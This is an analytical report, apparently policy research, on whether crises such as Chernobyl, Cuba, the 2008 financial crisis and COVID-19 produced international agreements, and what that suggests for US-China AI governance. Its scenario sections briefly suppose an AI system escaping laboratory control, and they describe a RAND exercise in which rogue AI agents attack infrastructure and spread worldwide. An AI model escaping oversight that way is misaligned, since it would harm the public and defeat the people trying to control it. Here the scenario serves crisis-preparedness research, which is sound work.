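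Oran Young studied how states create and change international regimes. Levy, Young and Zürn define these as social institutions, made up of principles, norms and rules, that influence how states and their subjects behave. Young (1982) names three pressures that change an existing regime: contradictions within it, shifts in the power structure beneath it, and forces from outside. A crisis is usually an outside force, so on this account regimes can also change without one. In *The politics of international regime formation*, Young asks why states build regimes for some cross-border problems but fail to for others that look similar. He thinks shocks make negotiations more likely to succeed, as do a solution that everyone can recognise and a workable way of checking compliance.

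Young's work on environmental regimes also shows why the shock only partly determines how a regime performs. *Institutional Dynamics* describes some regimes that start strong and decline, and others that are ineffective at first and improve. Young attributes the difference to how well a regime's internal features, such as its monitoring, funding and flexibility, fit the conditions around it.

Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2011) traced 40 years of international energy institutions and found long quiet periods broken by bursts of change. Shocks and dissatisfaction determined when the bursts came. Whether governments built on existing institutions or founded new ones depended on how similar the main powers' interests were. After the oil embargo of 1973, for example, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency, without the exporters, to protect themselves from the next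 embargo. An AI crisis could likewise produce an agreement among American allies that leaves China out.

### Which crises lead to agreements

According to Chatham House, four factors help determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance. First, people have to see the event as a threat to many countries, not as an isolated failure. Second, somebody needs the legitimate authority to decide quickly without a fight over who is in charge. Third, governments need existing pathways, such as legal mandates, international forums or emergency procedures, because crises speed up the use of these but rarely create them. Finally, the main actors' incentives have to be aligned well enough to keep the change going after the emergency.

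A wider set of cases, which takes in the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the ozone layer, suggests five conditions for an international agreement:

- an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring states together
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
- harm that crosses borders
- political alignment
- a solution that is ready to use.

The two lists agree most closely on institutions and incentives. Chatham House's framing of a disaster as a common threat is also more believable when the causes are clear and the harm crosses borders. Leaders can hardly present a disaster that way if they dispute its origin or if only one country suffered. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and led mainly to American reforms, whereas fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe and states agreed new treaties within months. Only the longer list makes a ready solution a separate condition,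 but Chatham House recommends drafting treaties in advance for the same reason. None of the five conditions exactly matches legitimate authority, though an institution with enough standing to bring states together would have some.

Chatham House also expects more from crises that harm all major powers equally. Equal harm would probably help by making it harder for one country to blame another or to see an advantage in what happened. It can't be essential, because international agreements were reached after Chernobyl, which hurt the Soviet Union far more than its Cold War rivals.

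We can't use either list to estimate how likely an agreement is after a given crisis, because both come from a handful of famous cases and "aligned incentives" comes close to describing the agreement it is supposed to explain. If incentives have to be aligned beforehand, the crisis doesn't align them. To support the second premise of the argument, that a crisis can change incentives, we need to explain how an event alters what a government wants from its rival.

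### Fear of the danger and fear of the rival

In the two-state game, a crisis can push a government in either direction. It may convince leaders that racing is more dangerous for everyone, which raises *c*, the expected loss from the shared danger. It may also convince them that whoever gets ahead will gain more, perhaps because the event showed how powerful the technology is. Call this extra gain from racing alone *b*. Racing while the other side holds back is then worth 4 + *b* − *c*, and the other payoffs stay the same. If a state thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will hold back, its average payoffs are:

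Restrain: 3*q* − *c* + *cq*

Race: 3*q* + *bq* + 1 − *c*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *q*(*c* − *b*) − 1. Restraint therefore pays only when *c* is greater than *b* and

***q* > 1/(*c* − *b*).**

Since *q* is a probability, restraint never pays if *c* − *b* is 1 or less. Suppose that before the crisis *c* was 2 and *b* was 0, so each state had to be more than 50% sure of the other. The crisis then doubles *c* to 4. What happens next depends on *b*:

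| Extra gain from racing alone (*b*) | Total payoff from racing alone | Trust needed before restraint pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | More than 25% |
| 2 | 2 | More than 50% |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | No amount is enough |

When *b* stays at 0, the crisis halves the trust each side needs. When *b* rises to 2, the two fears cancel out and agreement is no easier than before. When *b* rises to 3.5, racing alone is worth more than the 3 from mutual restraint, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments then race and get −3 each, even though they are twice as worried about disaster as they were before the crisis.

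Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had this kind of effect on the United States when the Soviet Union launched it in October 1957. It hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America, and many Americans concluded that they had fallen behind. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency and increased federal spending on science education. Politicians campaigned on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that turned out not to exist. Sputnik was sudden, visible and clearly Soviet, but Americans saw it as evidence of a Soviet lead rather than a danger both countries shared.

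The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, simulated a similar shock involving AI in one of its "Day After" exercises, in which players advise the US president during an imagined crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the exercise. Players first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks, within 12 months. Then an American company announced that it had reached AGI and asked for government help. Players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Both groups had the same briefing, so the news alone did not determine which danger players worried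 about more.

Who gets blamed for a crisis probably matters a great deal, because *c* affects a state's decision only if the state thinks its own racing could cause the disaster. A government that blames an accident on foreign carelessness may decide it is even more important that its own laboratories, which it considers safer, win the race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) makes a more hopeful argument that fear of losing control could lead states to a moratorium out of self-interest. Part of its evidence is that governments started setting up AI safety institutes soon after experts raised the alarm in 2023, when a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. This suggests that leaders respond to perceived danger. But a safety institute costs little and does not oblige a country to slow down, so it is weak evidence that leaders were nearly afraid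 enough to accept a moratorium.

### Four possible AI crises

Suppose many banks rely on the same few AI models, the models make the same mistake, and credit freezes. Investigators might argue for months over whether to blame the models, the banks or somebody who had manipulated them, but governments would have little reason to suspect an act of war. Chatham House thinks that economic crises affecting all major powers alike offer the best prospects for comprehensive governance. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, already has crisis procedures it could extend to AI.

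Rivals might still not see a common danger. If the failed models were American and Chinese banks mostly used Chinese ones, Beijing could treat the episode as a reason to keep American AI out. Even a successful agreement would probably cover only how banks use AI, since that is what financial regulators control, and not how frontier models are trained.

**An AI-assisted biological attack.** If terrorists were responsible, the United States and China would have a common enemy. NTI (2025), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented senior figures at the Munich Security Conference with a scenario about such misuse. NTI expects attacks to become easier as AI tools for biological design spread, which would expose every country to the same small groups. But if the attackers had used a Chinese model that anyone could download, many Americans would blame China for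 releasing it. People might also dispute whether AI had helped, as they disputed the origin of COVID-19. The Biological Weapons Convention would be an obvious place to negotiate, but it has no inspectors.

An attack could also make the weapon more attractive to others. For another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-made virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, much of which a country can build without an agreement with its rivals.

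**An autonomous weapons accident.** If an autonomous weapon chose the wrong target and killed another country's soldiers, the victim would know whom to blame but might not believe it was an accident. The immediate danger would be retaliation. Once that had passed, both sides would have a reason to prevent accidental war, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. They could build on the understanding about human involvement in military decisions that Bessent reported after Trump and Xi met in November 2026. Each army would still want weapons that react faster than the other's, so rules about when a machine may fire seem more likely than limits on developing the underlying AI.

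**A loss of control** comes closest to the shared danger in the game. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory, Chinese leaders, whose own companies were building similar systems, might conclude that they faced the same risk, or they might decide that the Americans had been reckless. There would be no AI equivalent of the IAEA to establish the facts. In the first days, people might not know that an AI was acting on its own.

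### What crisis exercises show

In a third *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how people would respond to that uncertainty. They ran the same two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with 50 players in total. The players, 17 of whom were current or former US officials, acted as the president's top national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack of unknown origin took over vehicles, drones and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

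The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They regarded a Chinese attack as an act of war, which called for moves to pre-empt China in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They doubted the United States could prepare to do both at once. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action. When they learned the truth, all four groups said cooperation with China was vital, and that a back channel to Beijing would help if it was in place before such a crisis.

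This supports the idea that one event can lead to either conflict or cooperation, depending on who gets the blame. But nobody played the Chinese government, so the exercise can't show whether Beijing would have believed the Americans or helped them. The organisers also told the players who was responsible, which might be the hardest thing to find out in a real crisis. And cooperating to contain an emergency is a much smaller commitment than a binding agreement on future AI. Girven says RAND has run such exercises 52 times with nine scenarios, and that their purpose is preparedness, not prediction.

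*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in which European officials faced a different conflict of interest. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer. To act against the company, ministers had to admit that they had backed the wrong product and accept the economic cost. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis.

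In the second turn, a rival model appeared with similar abilities and weights that anyone could download, so governments lost their leverage over FlowGPT. The crisis brought attention, money and political will, as Kingdon's account would suggest, but international negotiations were too slow to help while it lasted. The officials wanted multilateral arrangements they could activate quickly.

In *Intelligence Rising*, another tabletop game, teams represent the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies as they compete to develop extremely powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Races often ended in last-minute negotiations, which usually failed to find terms that satisfied both states. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the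 technology jointly, and at least one well-resourced team usually cheated on it. In those games, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the players had put more effort into verification.

In the games, the best outcomes came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. This is a reason not to rely on a crisis late in the race, when there is little time for these steps. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed governments that took strong action early and then lost interest, and they suggest that a warning shot might be needed to renew that interest. A crisis might therefore help if it comes early enough.

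These games are still weak evidence about real governments. The three facilitators, who also co-wrote the paper, reconstructed the patterns partly from memory and had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The rules also make companies race ahead unless governments act early. Nobody ran matched games with and without a warning shot, so we can't separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of the rules.

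### What surveys show

A randomised survey can make that comparison, although it can only ask people to imagine a crisis. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an experiment in which some participants read about an AI threat to national security and had to decide whether to authorise a military strike. They then gave higher chances than a control group that certain agreements would happen in the next 100 years:

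| Agreement between the United States and China | Control group | After reading the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

A combined test gave a *p*-value of 0.040, meaning that differences this large would appear about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. But participants reported what they expected to happen, not what they supported. Someone might think an agreement more likely after reading about a crisis and still oppose it. And 38% of those who read the scenario authorised the strike. Two other experiments, with about 40 Americans in each, measured support for cooperation. Neither a similar crisis scenario nor an exercise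 about whom to trust with superintelligence changed it significantly, though samples that small would detect only a large effect.

The best survey of what people want from AI rules is reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). In December 2025, the researchers asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal favoured either safety or innovation, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. They did not test the effect of a crisis.

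Across the whole sample, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and international to national rules by about 3. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing, which gives some support to the idea that a weapons accident could build demand for a treaty. But the two countries that matter most differed from the overall sample, with Chinese respondents preferring national rules and Americans showing no clear preference.

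People who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety. But support for international rules was stronger among those who already favoured solving global problems together, even if that meant giving up some national sovereignty. Lundgren and Tallberg note that public opinion on nuclear power has shifted sharply after prominent events, and they expect views on AI to change as people experience its effects. A frightening incident might therefore make Americans and Chinese want much stricter rules without making them want the same rules, and their governments could satisfy them with national laws.

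## Crises and the agreements that followed them

The argument's third premise is that lasting regimes in other fields mostly followed crises. Agreements that came soon after a disaster are easy to find, but some would probably have come anyway. Negotiators may have been close to a deal for years, and the crisis only sped it up. Knowing what governments had drafted before the crisis, and what had kept them from signing it, helps show whether the crisis was necessary.

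### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days they came close to nuclear war. Two agreements followed within ten months. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

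The hotline was the more direct result. During the crisis, messages between President Kennedy and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his last message read on Moscow radio to save time. American negotiators had suggested better emergency communications earlier that year, but after the crisis both governments knew why they needed them. A cable also cost little and didn't require either side to reveal secrets.

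*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the test ban's much longer history to public fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and worked out how to monitor a ban. They concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The three nuclear powers of the time then stopped testing and began to negotiate.

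By the spring of 1960, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had almost agreed on a nuclear test ban. It would cover all but small underground tests, which they would suspend temporarily. They still had to settle how long the suspension would last and how many inspections each country would accept, which their leaders could have done at a summit in Paris that May. But on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. Moscow also rejected a British and American offer to ban atmospheric tests alone. The Soviet delegation walked out of the three-power talks in January 1962, after 353 meetings, according to a chronology in Time. The U-2 and Berlin crises had therefore both set back a test ban before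 a later crisis appeared to help it.

The text of the eventual treaty predates the Cuban crisis. In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two drafts in Geneva, one banning all tests and the other leaving out underground tests. The American delegate offered to sign either, according to a United Nations record. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks, the Soviet Union accepted the second draft in July 1963 with two exceptions. The Americans gave up a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions, and in return the Soviets accepted a right to withdraw. The final talks in Moscow took less than two weeks.

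The missile crisis changed the leaders' mood. In their last letters of the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wrote that they wanted progress on arms control. But by December they were again arguing about inspections, with Khrushchev offering two or three a year and the Americans asking for eight to ten. Until late spring, according to Burr and Montford, Khrushchev refused to consider a ban that still allowed underground tests. They credit secret messages between the leaders, and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963, with breaking the deadlock.

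The two sides avoided the inspection problem by leaving underground tests out of the ban, which therefore needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Khrushchev admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak the Soviet Union was. This is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Other pressures were building. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, count 178 nuclear tests in 1962 alone, and worry about fallout grew as testing increased. Kennedy wanted a treaty partly to isolate China, which was about to build a bomb, while the Soviets feared a West German one. The crisis probably hastened an agreement that both governments already had several reasons to sign, but only on the part that required little trust. Underground testing became routine, and France and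 China stayed out. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, concludes that the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race, though it made testing more expensive for newcomers.

### Chernobyl and the duty to warn

Chernobyl is the best example of a disaster that led quickly to binding law. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until two days later, after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, detected abnormal radiation and Sweden demanded an explanation. Soviet scientists gave a full account only in late August, at an IAEA meeting in Vienna.

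On 26 September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl explosion, IAEA members adopted two treaties, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency. The Soviet Union and the United States both signed that day. The notification convention entered into force a month later and the assistance convention the following February.

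The negotiators could work through the IAEA, which had existed for 29 years, included both Cold War blocs, and had staff who could draft treaties as well as analyse accidents. It had also published voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Government experts needed only four weeks that summer to turn these guidelines into two conventions. Without the agency, a Western government would have had to invite the Soviet Union to a conference about a Soviet disaster, and the Soviet government might well have refused.

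The speed is less surprising given how little the conventions require. Under the notification convention, a state must notify others "forthwith" of a civil nuclear accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across a border. The state itself judges whether an accident qualifies, and reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. Under the assistance convention, a state asked for help must quickly say whether it can provide any, but it may refuse. Neither convention sets safety standards for reactors, gives inspectors access to them, or makes the country responsible pay for damage abroad. Governments adopted a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

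There is a strong case that Chernobyl caused governments to accept a binding duty to warn other countries, although much of the content of these agreements was already in the voluntary guidelines. Governments had been satisfied with those guidelines before 1986, and there is no sign that they were about to replace them with treaties. Soviet silence after the accident exposed the lack of any general duty to warn, and the new Soviet policy of openness, *glasnost*, made it easier for Moscow to accept one. The closest AI equivalent would be a duty to tell other governments when a dangerous system escapes control. That would be useful, but it would not stop companies from building other dangerous systems.

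### Two reactor accidents that produced no treaty

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The plant released very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. An official inquiry led to major reforms of American regulation, and the industry set up its own safety organisation. Other governments sent observers, studied the American reports and reviewed their own plants. Their countries had not been harmed, and the inquiry had found faults that the United States could correct by itself.

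The Three Mile Island accident produced no treaty, but it still had some international effect. In 1982 the IAEA started sending teams of experts to review safety at nuclear plants, though only when the host country invited them. The guidelines that became the Chernobyl conventions also date from the years after the accident. Counting only the agreements signed after each event would miss how this small accident helped the agency prepare for a much larger one.

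The response to Fukushima is harder to explain, because the accident had the same rating as Chernobyl on the official scale for nuclear accidents. A tsunami disabled the plant's cooling systems on 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The IAEA's members endorsed an action plan that September, about as quickly as they had adopted the Chernobyl conventions, but everything in the plan was voluntary.

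In 2013 Switzerland proposed a stronger measure, an amendment to the 1994 nuclear safety convention. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land, and to move existing plants towards the same standard. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. In February 2015, nearly four years after Fukushima, one of the two worst reactor accidents in history, the parties instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but creates no new legal obligations.

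### The financial crisis and rules without a treaty

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and credit froze around the world. Two months later, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit, and in April 2009 they created the Financial Stability Board. In December 2010 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, published Basel III, standards for how much capital banks need to absorb losses. Basel III raised the minimum for the most reliable kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's assets, weighted by their risk, and added a buffer of another 2.5%.

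The Financial Stability Board took over from the Financial Stability Forum, which governments had founded in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis, and the Basel Committee dates from 1974. China joined both bodies in 2009. This is a rare example of a crisis bringing the United States and China into the same regulatory system, although American leaders did not then see China as the rival they see today.

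Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the strong response partly to all major economies facing bank failures at the same time and to experts understanding how the trouble spread. Central banks and finance ministries also had emergency powers that let them avoid the usual obstacles. One lasting innovation is a scoring system for the world's most important banks. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and higher capital requirements. Wilkinson and colleagues also see a drawback in how little say poorer countries had in rules that affected them.

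The 2008 financial crisis caused the higher capital standards in Basel III. Before the crisis, regulators had been giving large banks more freedom to calculate their own capital needs, and Basel III reversed that trend. But Basel III is not a binding agreement, because the Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force. The Financial Stability Board's charter likewise states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. The rules bind banks because national regulators put them into domestic law.

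The case therefore gives mixed support to the argument about AI. It shows that a crisis can produce costly, detailed rules that most major economies apply even without a treaty, at least in an industry where companies need a licence that the regulator can revoke. Most governments have no such power over frontier AI companies, so a non-binding standard for AI might achieve much less.

### WannaCry and the limits of a brief shock

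WannaCry was malicious software that locked computers and demanded payment in bitcoin. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 machines in about 100 countries within a day. British hospitals cancelled appointments and operations, and the attack cost roughly $8 billion worldwide. WannaCry exploited a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, infecting computers whose owners had not installed the update. A security researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by registering a web address that the software was checking.

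Britain responded by centralising its handling of cyber emergencies, and the attack raised the standing of its new National Cyber Security Centre. The attack had little effect internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure, but they credit the attack with helping states clarify that hospitals and other critical infrastructure are off limits.

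Neither point is fully convincing. In 2015, governments had already agreed, through a United Nations group of experts, on a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure. A successor group was finishing its work when WannaCry struck, so states did have a forum. In June 2017, a few weeks after the attack, that group failed to agree on a report because its members were divided over how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber operations. The shock was too small or too brief to change their positions.

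Assigning blame was also awkward. The United States and Britain publicly accused North Korea that December, but the attackers had used a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. A treaty that addressed the whole problem would have had to restrict how powerful states collect and keep such tools, and neither the United States nor its rivals wanted those restrictions.

### COVID-19 and an unfinished treaty

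COVID-19 did far more damage than any other event in this section except the use of the atomic bomb, and it may have done more than that. Countries officially reported over 7 million deaths, but estimates that include deaths not attributed to the disease at the time range from 19 million to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020, but most governments made their own decisions about borders, lockdowns and vaccines.

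The International Health Regulations are a binding agreement that requires members of the World Health Organization (WHO) to report dangerous outbreaks. Members agreed in 1995 to revise these rules, and the SARS epidemic of 2003 hastened the revision, which they completed in 2005. The revised rules gave WHO no means of enforcing them, and many governments ignored its advice in 2020.

Talks on a new treaty began only in December 2021, nearly two years into the emergency. According to IISD, a research institute that follows international negotiations, the talks produced a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds. CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO* reports that a committee of the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, approved the text the following month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement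 by consensus on 20 May 2025, more than five years after WHO declared the emergency.

WHO describes its Pandemic Agreement as legally binding, but it does not yet bind any country. According to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional body for the Americas, countries can sign it only after the World Health Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens, and it enters into force after 60 of them have ratified it. As of December 2026, the Assembly has not adopted the annex, so no country has been able to sign or ratify the agreement.

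Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would get access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The main agreement already sets a target that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. Negotiators still disagree about what companies must promise, and when.

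Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two main proposals in the talks. African countries want supplying countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and every user to accept binding obligations from the start. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases, with different conditions for different users. It fears that strict contracts would slow research, burden small companies and encourage firms to get pathogens elsewhere. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly developing countries, put forward their own draft contracts.

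Governments missed their original May 2026 deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year. At the ninth round of talks in November, Algeria repeated on behalf of African states that sharing pathogens and sharing benefits were inseparable (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Afterward, countries reaffirmed that they intended to finish by May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). An architect of the original accord had warned in September that delay was dangerous (Health Policy Watch, 2026, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*). Yet that same month, some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). Nearly seven years after the first cases, COVID-19 no longer puts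 much pressure on them to finish quickly.

The United States will not be part of the agreement even if the other countries finish it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told the Assembly in 2025 that the United States would not participate (UN Geneva, 2025), and the country has since left WHO. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina against. The US delegation objected, among other things, to references to agreements that it has not joined (Cullinan, 2026). The US absence is a serious gap because the scheme depends on manufacturers, and several of the largest vaccine makers are American.

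COVID-19 led to one binding change. In June 2024 WHO members amended the International Health Regulations, adding a new alert level for pandemic emergencies, and the amendments took effect in September 2025. Amendments apply to every member that does not reject them in time, and the United States rejected these. Governments found it easier to amend an existing agreement than to create a new one, but even the amendments took more than four years.

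### Hiroshima, the Baruch Plan and the IAEA

Chesterman traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Governments then tried and failed to bring nuclear weapons under international control. Had they succeeded, the bombings would be the best precedent for the argument that durable AI agreements may arise only after a crisis.

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity itself. It would inspect countries for violations, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs only after these controls were working.

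The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed first. It had no bomb yet, and the American plan would have required it to stop trying to build one while the United States kept its weapons and knowledge. In December 1946 the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

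*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology, including several on this episode. In one of these, Zaidi and Dafoe find that the shock of the bomb led great powers to seriously discuss, for a few years, proposals that would normally have looked naive. Support then faded because of growing Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and concern for national sovereignty. In another, Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and conclude that a rival will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

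The IAEA came from a later and more modest initiative. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear weapons, and it was too late to prevent an arms race. States approved the agency's statute in October 1956, and it came into being in July 1957. It was to promote civil nuclear technology and check that countries did not use the agency's help for military purposes. It had no power over existing arsenals and could not stop a country from building a bomb with its own materials. The agency began inspecting all nuclear material in most countries without nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

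The bombings surely made nuclear energy a subject for diplomacy, and in that sense led to the IAEA. But they did not bring about international control, even though the United Nations had just opened and a detailed plan was ready within a year. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once both superpowers could destroy each other and saw an interest in stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons. If they are right, the superpowers would not act until the danger was mutual, and by then the shock of the bombings had long faded.

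### Which conditions explain the results

The table gives the time from each event to the adoption or signature of an agreement. The financial crisis is dated from the failure of Lehman Brothers, and COVID-19 from the declaration of an emergency. The last column applies the five conditions discussed earlier: a capable institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and a ready solution. Some of these judgements are debatable, especially those on political alignment.

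| Event | Agreement | Months | Legal force | Conditions present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and assistance conventions | 5 | Binding | All five |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA action plan | 6 | Voluntary | Institution, clear cause |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 7 | Not binding | Institution, clear cause, cross-border harm, alignment |
| | Basel III | 27 | Not binding; applied through national law | The same |
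| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Hotline | 8 | Binding | Clear cause, alignment, ready solution |
| | Limited Test Ban Treaty | 9 | Binding | Institution, clear cause, ready solution; alignment only by mid-1963 |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Amended health regulations | 52 | Binding, except on states that rejected them | Institution, cross-border harm |
| | Pandemic Agreement | 64 | Binding once in force; not yet open for signature | The same |
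| Hiroshima, 1945 | IAEA statute | 134 | Binding, but with no control of existing weapons | Institution, clear cause; a ready plan from 1946 |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | – | – | Institution, clear cause |
| WannaCry, 2017 | None | – | – | Cross-border harm |

The IAEA handled both Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the cause of each accident was clear, so neither a capable institution nor a clear cause can explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Fukushima did not. An institution may still be necessary for a fast response, since every agreement that took less than a year, except the hotline, came through an existing forum or built on one.

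Chernobyl did more harm across borders than Fukushima. It contaminated farmland in many countries, while most of the radioactive material that left Japan after Fukushima drifted over the Pacific or flowed into it. But COVID-19 harmed every country on Earth and has produced a slower and weaker response than either accident. Countries that suffered the same harm still had different interests, because only some had vaccine factories.

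Wilkinson and colleagues give a lot of weight to another possible explanation, the disputed origin of COVID-19. The dispute damaged relations between the United States and China during the pandemic, but it explains much less about the present deadlock, in which countries are arguing over who controls samples and who gets vaccines. Proof that the virus came from a market or a laboratory would not settle either question.

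The remaining factors, political alignment and a ready solution, both depend on how much the proposed agreement requires. A duty to report an accident places almost no burden on a government until it has one. The Swiss amendment after Fukushima could have required expensive work on old reactors, and the pathogen annex would commit companies to hand over part of their production when their own governments most want it. By 2011, the Chernobyl conventions had also already dealt with the less demanding part of the problem. Similarly, the superpowers agreed on the test ban as soon as they dropped the tests that would have required inspectors. Observers can also estimate beforehand how much a proposal requires, which they can rarely do for political alignment.

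Basel III is the main exception. Governments agreed to it even though it was expensive for banks, probably because they had just spent huge sums rescuing those banks and did not want to do so again. The rules also applied to every country's large banks, so no government had to fear that only its own banks would bear the expense. An AI crisis that was similarly expensive for all the major powers might have the same effect. These cases suggest that after most other kinds of AI crisis, governments would agree on hotlines and accident reports long before they agreed on limits to what their companies may build.

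## Agreements reached without a disaster

Between 1959 and 1995, governments signed treaties that restrict military activity in Antarctica, nuclear weapons in space, biological weapons and blinding lasers. No recent disaster forced them to act, and all four treaties are still in force, which counts against the view that durable agreements need a crisis. But the governments gave up little that they wanted, and they want frontier AI very much. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 are better comparisons, because the countries that signed them expected to give up something they valued.

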